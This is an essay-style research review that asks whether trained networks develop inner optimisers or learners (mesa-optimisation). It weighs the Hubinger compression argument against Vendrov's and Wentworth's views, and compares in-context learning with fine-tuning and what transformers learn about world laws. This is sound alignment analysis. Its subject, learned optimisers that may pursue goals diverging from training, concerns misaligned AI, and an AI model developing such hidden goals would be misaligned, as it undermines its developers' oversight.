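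There is also a theoretical limit on how much a better rule can gain from gradients alone. Fu and colleagues cite a 1983 result by Nemirovski and Yudin for smooth, bowl-shaped problems. In the worst case, if the problem has enough weights, every method that uses only gradients needs a number of steps that grows in proportion to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error. For a given condition number, a learned rule can therefore reduce the steps only by a constant factor. Momentum, for example, cuts 345 steps to a few dozen, but each further thousandfold cut in the error still takes dozens more. The limit doesn't apply to iterative Newton, because it uses curvature. Real networks have more complicated losses, so the result doesn't set an exact ceiling for Celo2.

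In other work, described by Lehman (2025), Oh and colleagues used an algorithm to create a reinforcement learning method as good as the best that people had designed. These systems show that a learned update rule can outperform the standard hand-written one at training large models. But they use gradients from the same training data and don't reason about what the model is learning, so they don't support premise 3 of Ruthenis's argument, that deliberate reasoning is more powerful than blind optimisation.

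### Does learning to learn count as mesa-optimisation?

The neuroscientist Matt Botvinick and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a network with a memory on bandit problems, which are repeated choices between slot machines with unknown payoffs. Each episode had new machines. After training, the network tried the machines and then settled on the better one, even with its weights frozen. *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, an Alignment Forum post by Adam Scholl, discusses this work and started an argument about what such findings prove.

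The alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied that this followed from "extremely basic RL theory". Suppose one machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the player doesn't know which is which. A player who ignores the results wins half the time on average, while one who stays after a win and switches after a loss wins 68% of the time from the second round on. If training works at all, it will produce a policy that reacts to past results, so Shah thought nobody should change their mind on seeing one.

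Shah accepted that the network was learning through its activations and that it was reasonable to call this a separate learning algorithm, but objected to treating it as evidence of search. "Stay after a win, switch after a loss" is a table with two entries and doesn't involve comparing plans. We can't tell from good behaviour whether a network is searching or has stored a good rule, so Shah called the work "~zero evidence" that the weights encoded a search algorithm.

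Scholl answered that experienced machine-learning researchers had presented the result as a discovery. Scholl also pointed to an experiment designed to distinguish simple reward-following from planning with an internal model. The experimenters had interpreted its results as evidence of planning. In related work at OpenAI, a network learned to escape mazes, and Scholl found it hard to imagine it doing this quickly without something like search. Evan Hubinger agreed with Shah that the bandit result was not new evidence of mesa-optimisation, although in 2019 Hubinger and colleagues had called these two lines of work the closest that existing machine learning had come to producing it.

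Shah is right about the bandits. The maze result is somewhat better evidence, because a fixed rule is less likely to do well in an unfamiliar maze, but simple rules can still do well. Someone who keeps one hand on the wall will find the exit of many mazes without comparing two routes. Telling search from a simple rule requires looking at the network's computation, as von Oswald and colleagues could do with a single layer. They found a gradient step, which involves no search or planning.

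## Would training select for an inner optimiser, and keep it?

The transformers that von Oswald and colleagues studied had to learn at runtime, because every sequence followed a new random rule. In most training data, some answers repeat, so SGD can also lower the loss by storing them in the weights. An inner optimiser then has to outperform the stored answers for as long as training continues.

### The compression argument

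Hubinger and colleagues gave the best-known reason to expect an inner optimiser. Training tends to find simple models, and a short search procedure can replace a long list of answers.

Their example is a maze. Suppose the way out passes 1,000 junctions, each with two exits, so storing the route takes 1,000 bits. A program that can solve any maze might take 2,000 bits, or about 250 characters of code, which is longer than the stored route. But storing the routes through three such mazes, or through one maze with 3,000 junctions, would take 3,000 bits, so the program would be shorter. If training favoured short descriptions strongly enough, it could therefore produce a general maze-solver even if it used only one long maze.

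Compression works only if the answers have something in common. If the labels are random noise, no procedure is much shorter than a list of them, and tic-tac-toe needs so few rules that there is little to compress. Chess and Go suit the argument best because they have far too many positions to list, but looking ahead along promising moves works in all of them. Engineers wrote that search by hand in the leading programs of 2019, so those programs show that search is useful in such games, but not that SGD would find it.

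Evolution may also have been under more pressure to compress than SGD is, because it specifies a brain indirectly, through DNA, whereas SGD sets every weight directly.

### Vendrov's objection

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov accepts that search programs are short but doubts that SGD selects for short programs. A short program can still take a long time to run. His extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. It may be the shortest sorting program, but it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items. Programmers like short programs because their own time usually costs more than the computer's. Vendrov thinks this preference leads people to expect too much search in trained networks.

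A network has a fixed amount of computation for each pass, so the more it uses to compare candidates, the less it has left for running a good set of rules. In the maze, following a stored route takes one lookup per junction, while a search may have to explore most of the dead ends. A network with too few layers to finish the search gains nothing from the search program being short.

Vendrov allows for exceptions such as randomly generated mazes, which have no regularities to exploit, so a network may have no more efficient method than search. The objection also does not rule out inner optimisers that steer towards a target without comparing candidates.

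### Wentworth's reply

John Wentworth answered that efficient search narrows the options step by step instead of testing one complete plan after another. *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022) gives the example of someone planning a trip to the shops. If their calendar is nearly full, they first look for a free hour, because that rules out the most plans, and then choose a shop close to wherever they will be.

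Wentworth also describes a general way to find such shortcuts, which is to drop most of the constraints, solve the easier problem and use its solution as a guide. If we ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest way out is a straight line, and its length suggests which passage to explore first. The same estimate works for any destination. A network could use one set of guides for many goals, and one search procedure for many smaller problems within a larger one. This reduces the computation needed for search and makes a general procedure more compact than a separate solution for every problem.

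Vendrov commented that the post had made inner algorithms like A* (a route-finding method that uses distance estimates of this kind) seem substantially more likely, despite the computation they need. But Vendrov thought that reusing a procedure on smaller problems would favour search only in networks that feed their results back into themselves, which the popular transformers didn't do. Some models now do something similar by writing out their reasoning and reading it back, so this restriction matters less than it did in 2022.

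Vendrov still rejected the compression argument. If GPT-3's 175 billion weights contained a short program, Vendrov argued, researchers should have been able to reproduce the model with ten to a hundred times fewer weights, but they had managed only about a factor of two before performance fell sharply. Vendrov thought networks generalise because training keeps their weights small, which is a different kind of simplicity from having a short description. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, replied that the two kinds may be more closely related than they seem, and that being able to remove half the weights would already be a sign of strong compression.

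Part of the disagreement is about the word "search". Vendrov and Wentworth both count A* and gradient descent as search, but Vendrov pointed out that Wentworth's broader definition would also include Gaussian elimination, which evaluates no candidates. Wentworth replied that "search" and "optimisation" were nearly synonyms in this usage. SGD could therefore produce a general problem-solver that hardly compares candidates, and both would be right by their own definitions. A follow-up post, *Searching for Search*, says that "we don't even know what 'search' is".

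They also disagree about how strongly SGD favours compact procedures, and experiments can help resolve that disagreement. Thane Ruthenis added a reason for generality that doesn't depend on compactness. Agents in the real world often face new problems, so they cannot have memorised the answers. Ruthenis thought something similar already applied to machine learning, where developers avoid repeating training examples.

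### Weak learning algorithms and hard tasks

Some alignment writers expect inner learners wherever a weak learning algorithm faces a hard task. If rewards are rare, for example, SGD gets little information from each episode. An inner learner could make up for this by working out which actions bring it closer to success.

The toy model from Hubinger and colleagues shows how this could happen. In the earlier example, training had 1,000 bits to divide among 40 situations, which gave 25 bits per situation, or 35 with the best inner optimiser. If the task takes 30 bits per situation, training can supply enough only with the inner optimiser. If training had 2,000 bits, it could supply 50 per situation without one. An inner optimiser therefore has less to add when the outer learner is strong.

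This converse holds only if the task has a ceiling, beyond which more bits don't lower the loss. In the toy model, the inner optimiser adds 10 bits per situation however much training there is, so without a ceiling it remains worth having. Better training also can't supply information that doesn't exist until the episode begins. However well a network has learned from past coins, it has to see the next coin flipped to learn its bias. A strong outer learner replaces an inner one mainly for answers that come up again.

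### Which data make in-context learning appear

The puzzle network that learned to divide shows why storing answers can work better than computing them, even when the answers vary. Suppose the multiplier is always 2 or 4, and the solved pairs contain some noise. Given "2 goes to 7", division suggests a multiplier of 3.5. A network that has stored the two possible multipliers can instead pick 4, which has a probability of about 98% if the noise typically has a size of about 1. The network with the stored multipliers does better throughout training, but it will still use 4 on a new puzzle whose multiplier is 3.5.

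Researchers call the first solution generalising and the second memorising. The memorising network also uses its input, but only to recognise which stored task it is facing. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) point out that recognising a known task takes less input than working out a new one. So on familiar tasks, the memorising network learns faster at runtime, even though it relies more on its weights.

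The mix of training data affects which solution appears. According to *Contrast Matters* (2026), Chan and colleagues showed in 2022 that networks learn in context when related examples come in bursts, so that the input often contains something relevant to the question. Without bursts, networks stored the answers in their weights. They learned to do both when a few items were common and most were rare. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes one explanation, which is that a network at first does better by using the input because it has seen too few examples of a rare item to store a good answer. As it sees more examples, the stored answer becomes more accurate than the one it gets from the input.

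The number of different tasks also matters. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the loss on new tasks rose during training with 10 tasks but fell steadily with 100.

Gibson and colleagues measured this effect in two-layer transformers. Each training sequence moved at random among ten states, with probabilities set by one of $K$ tables. To predict well, the network could store the $K$ tables and identify which one was in use, or it could count how often each state had followed the current one earlier in the sequence. Counting also works for tables that were not in its training data.

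| Number of tables | What the network did |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Stored the tables and never learned to count pairs of states |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Learned to count, then switched to stored tables |
| More than about 7,000 | Should go on counting indefinitely |

The lower threshold depends on whether a network learns to count before it memorises the tables. Learning to count took about the same time however many tables there were, but memorising took longer with more tables. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on 94 tables, varying only the random starting weights. Some learned to count early, and others still hadn't after 50,000 training steps.

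They then slowed down the part that does the counting, which raised the threshold about twofold. Telling the network which table was in use made memorising faster and raised the threshold about tenfold. This supports the claim that a strong outer learner leaves less room for an inner one, although the researchers helped the network memorise by giving it information, not by improving SGD.

The upper threshold seems to depend on how much the network can store. A table for ten states has 90 independent probabilities, so 7,000 tables contain 630,000. But the figure of 7,000 is extrapolated from how long smaller sets took to memorise, because no finite training run can show that a network never switches. A second method gave about 5,000.

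### In-context learning can fade

In 2023 Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning could appear during training and later disappear. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) studied how this happens in a small transformer with two attention layers.

The network saw two labelled images of handwritten characters, then had to label a third. The third image always showed the same character as one of the first two. Each of the 12,800 characters kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either copy the label of the matching image or learn every character's label.

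The researchers swapped the two labels in the input to find out which it was doing. A network that reads the labels from the input gives the swapped label, while one that relies on its weights gives the label from training. At first, the network mostly read from the input. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, and after that the network mostly gave the labels from training.

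The final strategy still partly relied on the input. The network could hardly label a character when the right label was missing from the input, but it picked the right label 98.7% of the time when that label was present, even next to the wrong image. In effect, the weights stored which label belonged to each character, and the input narrowed the choice to two.

Both strategies also used the same second layer, which copied a label from the input and hardly changed during the switch. The change was mainly in how the first layer prepared the information. The shared layer helps explain how SGD could reach in-context learning at all. When the researchers gave characters new labels in every sequence, so that only in-context learning could work, the network learned very slowly. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer from a network that had finished training on fixed labels. Hubinger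 and colleagues had worried that SGD could not find an optimiser whose parts are useless until they are all in place. Here, training on fixed labels had already built one of the parts for another purpose.

But too much memorising prevented in-context learning. When the researchers first trained the network until it relied fully on fixed labels, it didn't learn to read new labels from the input, even on data that had produced this ability before.

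Singh and colleagues thought in-context learning was displaced because it had to match two different drawings of the same character, which made it slightly less accurate in the end. When they made the matching image identical to the one the network had to label, in-context learning lasted in both the small network and a 12-layer one. Without this change, it also started to decline in the larger network, but much more slowly than in the small one, and the experiment ended before the ability disappeared.

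### Accuracy against complexity

If memorising gives a lower loss, why does the generalising solution ever come first? Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain it as a trade between accuracy and complexity. The generalising solution is simpler, so training starts out favouring it. The memorising solution has to contain every task, but its better predictions count for more as training goes on. They write the balance as

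$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

Here $N$ is the amount of training and $D$ is the number of tasks. $\Delta L$ is the memorising solution's advantage in loss, and $\Delta K^{\beta}$ is the penalty for its extra complexity. The network is mostly generalising when $\eta$ is negative and mostly memorising when it is positive. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ depend on the network and the task.

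Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, so the evidence for memorising grows with the square root of $N$. If adding tasks doubles the complexity penalty, the switch comes after four times as much training. If the extra tasks also halve the loss advantage, it comes after 16 times as much. With enough tasks, the switch may never happen in practice.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on predicting draws from urns, on linear regression and on a classification task. They estimated each solution's complexity by compressing its code and data with ordinary file-compression programs. After fitting only the three constants for each setting, they predicted the transformers' outputs throughout training, and in the regression task the predictions accounted for an average of 97% of the variation. As the formula implied, the time before the switch grew faster than the number of tasks. Widening part of the network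 made memorising more common, which is consistent with a smaller penalty for complexity in larger networks.

This gives the compression argument some support, at least early in training. A preference for short solutions predicts which one comes first, but it doesn't stop training from replacing that solution with a longer one that has a lower loss. The good fit also doesn't prove that SGD responds to program length, because other measures of simplicity could rank the two solutions the same way.

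In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) propose one such kind. They studied linear regression with much simpler learners, which only combine a fixed set of features. These learners pick up low-degree polynomials before high-degree ones, so they learn in stages. They first predict from the average of the training tasks. Next they learn a degree-three term, which multiplies each known answer by its input and by the new input. Apart from the step size, this is roughly the one-step gradient-descent prediction that an attention layer can compute. At this stage the learners do well on new tasks. With more data they learn higher-degree terms, which pull their answers towards the tasks they were trained on. In one experiment, the error on new tasks was lowest after about a million examples and was rising again by ten million.

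On this account, the generalising solution is an unfinished version of the memorising one. An inner learner can therefore appear without any pressure for short code, because SGD doesn't have to select between two rival programs. That fits Vendrov's view that the simplicity of networks has little to do with program length. But the theory covers only linear regression with normally distributed inputs.

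Turnbull and Simon also question whether the number of tasks matters in itself. They trained 12-layer transformers on 256 regression tasks, which normally led to memorising. When they adjusted the tasks so that their statistics matched a bell curve more closely, the transformers kept generalising until the end of training. A simpler network generalised almost perfectly from just four well-chosen tasks and had not memorised them after a billion examples. A larger random set of tasks usually helps because it represents the full range better, which leaves smaller differences for a memorising network to exploit.

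### When training keeps an inner learner

An inner learner is useful only if episodes differ in a way that affects the answer. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes character-labelling experiments with eight labelled images in the input. With fixed labels, in-context learning rose early and then gradually declined. When the labels changed in every sequence, in-context learning was the only correct solution, and the networks differed mainly in when and how reliably they learned it. Variation therefore favours keeping an inner learner, but Singh and colleagues found that variation can also make one harder to learn if nothing else rewards its parts.

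Storing the answers must also be too difficult or too slow for the network being trained. A larger network can store more, so data that keeps an inner learner in a small network may not do so in a large one. In the same experiments, networks that ran the same layers repeatedly relied more on the input than ordinary networks with the same number of processing steps did, possibly because repeated layers have fewer separate weights and so can store less. Large language models train on far more varied data than any of these networks, and have much less opportunity to memorise an answer that appears only once.

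Finally, the network needs enough computation at runtime. Even copying a label from a matching image usually takes two attention layers. The strategy that replaced copying in Singh and colleagues' network needs only one. A deliberate search needs much more computation, which is why Hubinger and colleagues expected memory between steps to favour inner optimisers.

Ruthenis's surveillance predictor meets the first condition because each video shows different people doing different things. It probably meets the second for those details too, because it couldn't store every possible walk through every building. Training would therefore favour keeping a procedure for working out what is particular to each video, if the network has enough computation to run it. But the weights can store whatever recurs across videos, so the inner learner would contribute least to the general part of the world-model.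 That is the part where it would have to outperform SGD to support the strongest form of Ruthenis's argument.

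## Does a language model learn more from text it reads or text it is trained on?

The most direct way to test claim (a) is to give a language model the same text in two ways. In one, the text goes into the model's input and the weights stay fixed. In the other, engineers fine-tune the model on the text, then ask it questions without showing the text again. Of two careful comparisons of this kind, one found that models learned invented facts better by reading, while the other found that they learned artificial grammars better through fine-tuning.

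### Invented facts

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The facts had to be new to the model, so most used made-up words, as in "femp are more dangerous than glon". The researchers scored the model by which of the possible answers it assigned the highest probability.

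One test used the "reversal curse", which Berglund and colleagues had described. A model fine-tuned on "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" can complete that sentence, but often can't name the director when given the film. The training set had 3,600 examples about fictional celebrities. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. Gemini was almost always right when it had the examples in its input, and almost never right after plain fine-tuning.

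The fine-tuned model scored near zero, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, because it always preferred names it had seen after a description. The training set contained such names because it also described other celebrities in both orders. The model had learned which names can follow a description, but not which name belonged to the description in the question.

The other tests gave reading a smaller advantage:

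| What the model had to do | Reading compared with plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Name a celebrity from a description | Almost always right, compared with almost never |
| Reverse a nonsense comparison | Somewhat better |
| Draw a conclusion from two linked statements | Much better |
| Reverse or combine facts from a large hierarchy | Better |
| Work out a category's properties from its parent category | Hardly any better |

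The hierarchy had 110 categories based on real animals and objects, with their names replaced by nonsense words ("gruds are a type of abmes" stood for "dogs are a type of mammal"). Plain fine-tuning did better than chance at reversing these facts, probably because other facts gave clues. For example, learning that eagles have wings could help a model connect them with birds. In the last test, the training data gave only each category's parent and the model had to infer everything else, which was hard with both methods.

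Reading also had weaknesses. The model handled long inputs poorly, so for the largest datasets the researchers showed it only a random eighth of the documents. Reading became much less accurate when they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense. A smaller version of Gemini did worse on some tests when it read the data than after plain fine-tuning.

### Why fine-tuning misses the reverse

A language model learns to predict each word from the words before it. When it trains on the sentence about Daphne Barrington, SGD makes the film more likely after the name. It doesn't make the name more likely after the film, because the name comes first and the model has to predict it without having seen the film. A model that reads the sentence has both the name and the film in its input and can infer either from the other.

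*Latent learning* (2025) compares this with rats that explore a maze and pick up information they don't yet need. It suggests that remembering particular episodes lets an animal use past experience flexibly, while slower learning in the cortex may be more closely tied to the original task or format.

The reversal curse isn't a fixed limit of gradient training, though. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with a billion weights answered 50% of reversed questions correctly after a change to its mix of fine-tuning data. The model answered almost none correctly when it trained only on the forward statements.

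The curse is also much milder for facts that models learn in their main training. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Among the facts that GPT-5 could reproduce in their original context, it recalled 82.9% when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. The models did no worse on reversed questions when they could choose from a list of answers, so the weights did link the two ends of the fact, but the models had trouble producing the answer without the list. Some of these facts probably appeared in both orders in the training data, which would make the curse look milder than it is.

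Earlier training can also change how well later fine-tuning works. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two copies of a small model on the capitals of fictional countries. One copy was trained on each fact in five forms, including a question, a command and a statement, while the other was trained only on statements. Both then had identical training on new capitals, all written as statements.

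Both copies could complete "The capital of X is". On "- Capital of X:", a form neither had seen in training, the copy that had seen only statements got 0% right and the other got 97.7%. Four times as much training on the new facts didn't help the first copy. Even a model whose earlier lessons gave the wrong capitals scored 64% on the new form. This experiment tested new phrasings, not reversals, but it shows that earlier SGD training can make later SGD updates more useful, so learning to learn isn't limited to a model's activations.

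### Training on the model's own inferences

Lampinen and colleagues found that they could close the gap by letting the model read first and then training it on what it had worked out. In one version, Gemini rewrote each sentence in other ways, including in reverse. In another, it had the whole training set in its input and listed everything that followed from a particular document. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the original data and this new text.

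Fine-tuning then did about as well as reading on the celebrities, and better on several other tests. The added text contained no new facts, because everything in it followed from the original data. But SGD trains only on the sentences it is given, not on what they imply. Once the data includes "The director of *A Journey Through Time* is Daphne Barrington", the model has to predict the name from the film's title, so SGD can store the link.

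The fine-tuned model may have done better because it already had many of the conclusions, whereas the model that read the text had to find them in a long input for every question. Lampinen and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that fine-tuning made the nonsense words more familiar.

*New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) found a similar pattern with 75 invented news items and the Qwen 2.5 family of models. One item said that mathematicians had defined the "addiplication" of $x$ and $y$ as $(x+y) \cdot y$, and a question asked for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Models with at least 3 billion weights did well when the news was in their input but badly after plain fine-tuning on it. Smaller models often failed even with the news in their input.

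The best remedy was to have the model write questions about the news, answer them with the news in its input, and then train on only the questions and answers. For the larger models, this worked almost as well as reading the news when the news was about mathematics or coding, but it helped less with other kinds of news.

The models learned almost nothing when the news came before the questions and answers in the training text, so the news had to be left out. Park and colleagues think this is because a model that has just read the news can already predict the answers, which leaves little error for SGD to correct. Lampinen and colleagues similarly found that their added text helped more when they split documents into separate sentences, so that the model couldn't use an earlier sentence to predict a later one.

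So a good inner learner can prevent SGD from storing what the inner learner has learned. Something like this happened in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, where selection pressure to fix the last few genes was weak once organisms could set them by learning. This effect is a problem for claim (b), because the better a model is at using its input, the less SGD improves the model by training on that input.

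### Thinking about remembered facts

Lampinen and colleagues didn't test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Two of them worked on a follow-up, *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026), which used Gemini 2.5 Flash and a simplified version of the hierarchy. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the facts, then used reinforcement learning to train it to reason from memory, without the facts in its input.

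When a conclusion combined two facts, a model that thought about the facts it remembered did about as well as one that read them all. For example, a model that remembers that gruds are abmes, and separately that abmes are warm-blooded, can write down both facts and combine them. This skill also carried over to a second set of facts left out of the reinforcement learning. But adding inferences to the training data gave no improvement on facts for which nobody had generated inferences.

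Thinking helped less with pure reversals, where no chain of other facts leads to the answer. In one successful attempt, the model had to name a free-diver who swam with the Kraken. It recalled one fictional celebrity after another and checked each description against the question. Each check goes from name to description, the direction SGD had stored, so a search can make up for the missing link from description to name. But the model has to think of the right name and recall its description correctly. Overall, it did much worse on these questions than when it read the data, though better than a fine-tuned model that didn't think.

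Calderon and colleagues found that thinking was more effective for facts from ordinary training, where it reduced GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 percentage points to 2. Some of the weakness of fine-tuning in these experiments therefore comes from models answering immediately, and they can partly overcome it by using more computation at runtime.

### Artificial grammars

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared reading and fine-tuning on strings of symbols generated by made-up grammars. It tested 18 open models with 0.5 billion to 13 billion weights.

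In one grammar, a unit called A10 can be 31 or 123, A11 can be 65 or 645, and A12 can be 87 or 987. Higher-level rules combine these units into longer sequences. For example, A11, A12 and A10 in that order can give 658731. A full string has about 50 symbols. The models received only the strings and had to learn the rules from them.

A low loss on new strings from the same grammar doesn't prove that a model has learned the rules, since it may also have a low loss on strings that break them. The two models' losses also aren't directly comparable, because the model that reads the text has a long input before the test string and the fine-tuned model doesn't.

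Ghosh and colleagues therefore used what they call a discriminative test. They created invalid strings by making small changes to valid ones, with a single edit per string in the main comparison. For example, changing the last digit of 658731 to 2 makes it invalid, because this grammar never allows a 2 right after a 3. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen valid string has a lower loss than a randomly chosen invalid one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

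After fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. Scores from reading varied much more. Some models could fit only a few dozen strings in their input, so the researchers used at most 32 examples to compare reading across all 18. The best families, Qwen and Mistral, averaged 0.78, while Llama 3 averaged 0.59. With equal numbers of examples, fine-tuning beat reading in most models, although reading came close in a few. The gap grew as the number of examples increased.

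The limit of 32 examples doesn't fully explain why reading did worse. In a separate experiment, models that accept longer inputs read up to 1,536 strings, or about 77,000 symbols. They stopped improving well before the end, and some got worse.

Reading and training worked about equally well on related languages. The researchers taught a model one grammar, then tested it on versions with between one and five changed rules. Both methods did well only on the version with one change. This result is weak evidence about flexible generalisation, because nothing in the original strings implied the new rules. For example, one change replaced 123 with 132, which a model that had learned the original grammar perfectly should treat as an error. In Lampinen's tests, by contrast, the right answers followed from the data.

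The researchers also tuned only some of the settings. For each model, they chose the best number of passes through the data, up to 50, and the best number of times to repeat the examples in the input, but they kept the learning rate and batch size fixed. Better values for these might have helped fine-tuning, so this limitation doesn't weaken the finding that fine-tuning did better.

### Why the results differ

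The two studies tested different kinds of learning. In Lampinen's, each fact appears explicitly in the text, and the difficulty is using it in a new way. In Ghosh's, the learner has to infer a grammar's rules from hundreds of strings, each of which gives only a little evidence about which symbols can follow which. SGD is well suited to this because each string changes the weights slightly, and the effects of the regularities the strings share add up.

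The amount of data also matters. Lampinen and colleagues tested a made-up mathematical procedure that, for example, changes $b^x$ into $x^b$ and has its own rules for sums and products. The model that read the examples did better when there were few of them, but its performance hardly changed with more examples, while fine-tuning kept improving.

Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, give a formula that helps explain this. They measure learning by how many bits the data saves when the model predicts something new. The average saving is

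$$I(Q;Z) + D(P_Q \,\|\, p_0) - L$$

$Q$ is the thing to predict, and $Z$ is what the model has kept from the data, in its activations or its changed weights. The first term is the information $Z$ holds about $Q$. The second is the most the model could gain by correcting its general expectations $p_0$ to match the true frequencies $P_Q$, for instance by learning the format of the answers. The last term, $L$, is what the model loses by predicting less well than $Z$ allows.

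If all the data fits in a transformer's input, the model keeps all of it, so fine-tuning can do better than reading only by using the data better. If the data doesn't fit, a model that only reads loses the rest. Chlon and Huang tested this on a small transformer trained to solve regression problems from examples in its input. When all the examples fitted, every fine-tuning schedule they tried made the model worse. When it could read only the last eight examples, fine-tuning worked better than reading once there were 128 examples in total. When it could read the last 16, this happened at 256.

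But fitting the data in the input isn't enough if the model uses its input poorly. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, predicted new passages of Shakespeare 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token (a word or part of a word) better after fine-tuning on sample passages than after reading the same passages, which all fitted in its input.

Prior knowledge can make reading look more powerful than it is. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) tested a small Qwen model on capital cities. The model was right 2.7% of the time without examples and 92.4% of the time with two. Two examples can't teach a model the capitals of other countries, so it already knew those from training, and the examples showed it what kind of answer to give.

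When a model has no such knowledge, reading becomes less effective, more so than fine-tuning. Ghosh and colleagues wrote some of their grammars in symbols that the models had hardly seen in training. The rules were the same, but reading worked worst with these symbols, while fine-tuning still worked well. This agrees with the result Lampinen and colleagues got when they gave the celebrities nonsense names. In both cases, the text fell outside what the model had learned to expect in training.

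### SGD trained the reader

In all of these experiments, both methods start from the same trained weights, but that training prepared the model much better for learning from text it reads than for learning through fine-tuning. The training data included a huge number of passages in which the earlier text helped predict what came next, so SGD repeatedly reinforced weights that used the input well. Ordinary training doesn't directly favour weights that will respond well to later fine-tuning. The experiments therefore compare a learning procedure that months of SGD have improved with a general-purpose update rule.

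Further training can also change how a model reads. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, gave 17 models prompts in which copying a nearby example gave one answer and following the stated rule gave another. About a third of the models tended to copy. Training on artificial documents that defined something and then asked about it made models more likely to follow the rule.

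Results that favour reading therefore support a limited form of claim (a), that a model SGD has already trained can learn more from some new texts by reading them than by training on them. But the grammar results suggest that, for Ruthenis's surveillance predictor, SGD would still be better at finding weak patterns spread across many videos.

These comparisons also give both methods the same data but not the same amount of computation. Computing gradients makes each training pass over a text take about as much computation as three readings, so fifty passes take about as much as 150 readings. If the model had to reread the text for every question, fine-tuning would use less computation after 150 questions. Storing the activations avoids most of the rereading, but the model still has to attend to them for each question. Which method learns more per unit of computation therefore depends on how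 often the model will need what it has learned.

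## Can reasoning find the rules of an environment that gradient training misses?

Fine-tuning did well on the artificial grammars because SGD adds up weak patterns across many examples. But a pattern can predict well without being the rule that produced the data. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler predicted the positions of planets by fitting ellipses to their orbits. Isaac Newton later derived those ellipses from a law of gravity that also explained much else. If gradient training finds only patterns like Kepler's ellipses, while a reasoner can find laws like Newton's, that would strongly support premise 3 of Ruthenis's argument.

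### Good predictions, wrong laws

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. The training data contained 20 billion tokens, each giving one coordinate of a planet or a sun, and the network learned to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

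Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. To see whether the network had learned anything like this, the researchers fine-tuned it to output the force on a planet instead of the planet's next position. They started with our own solar system, giving the network the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

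They then fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems, and used symbolic regression to search for a short formula that fit its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. Three of the five leave out distance, which implies that a planet would feel the same pull however far it was from its sun.

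The network was given only positions, which contain little information about a planet's mass because that mass has almost no effect on its orbit. To make up for this, the researchers included two labelled points from each test system in the fine-tuning data. Within one system only the distance changes, so two known forces should be enough to work out the others. They also tested a very simple model that was given the true masses, velocities and positions and based each prediction on the two most similar training points. Its predictions implied the correct law in all five samples, although it did not have to infer anything from the orbits.

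In a retest, the researchers trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose movements do reveal the masses. The implied law was $F \propto m_1/e^r$, which correctly has the force falling with distance but is still wrong.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues also developed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. It fine-tunes a network on many small, made-up datasets and checks whether the network generalises as if it used a particular world-model. Many rules fit each small dataset, so the rules the network learns reveal its assumptions.

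The method is easiest to follow with Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. The researchers gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the network on 100 sequences of moves, each with the label of the board it led to. Then they checked its predictions for other sequences and repeated the procedure with 100 sets of labels. Different sequences can lead to the same board, and a network that bases its predictions on the board should always give those sequences the same label. Its labels for different boards should match no more often than chance.

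A transformer trained on 20 million games chose legal moves 99.9% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with random starting weights, trained only on the test's made-up labels, scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, learning the game did not make the network more likely to reason from the board.

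For the orbits, the made-up labels were simple functions of the planets' masses, velocities and positions. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

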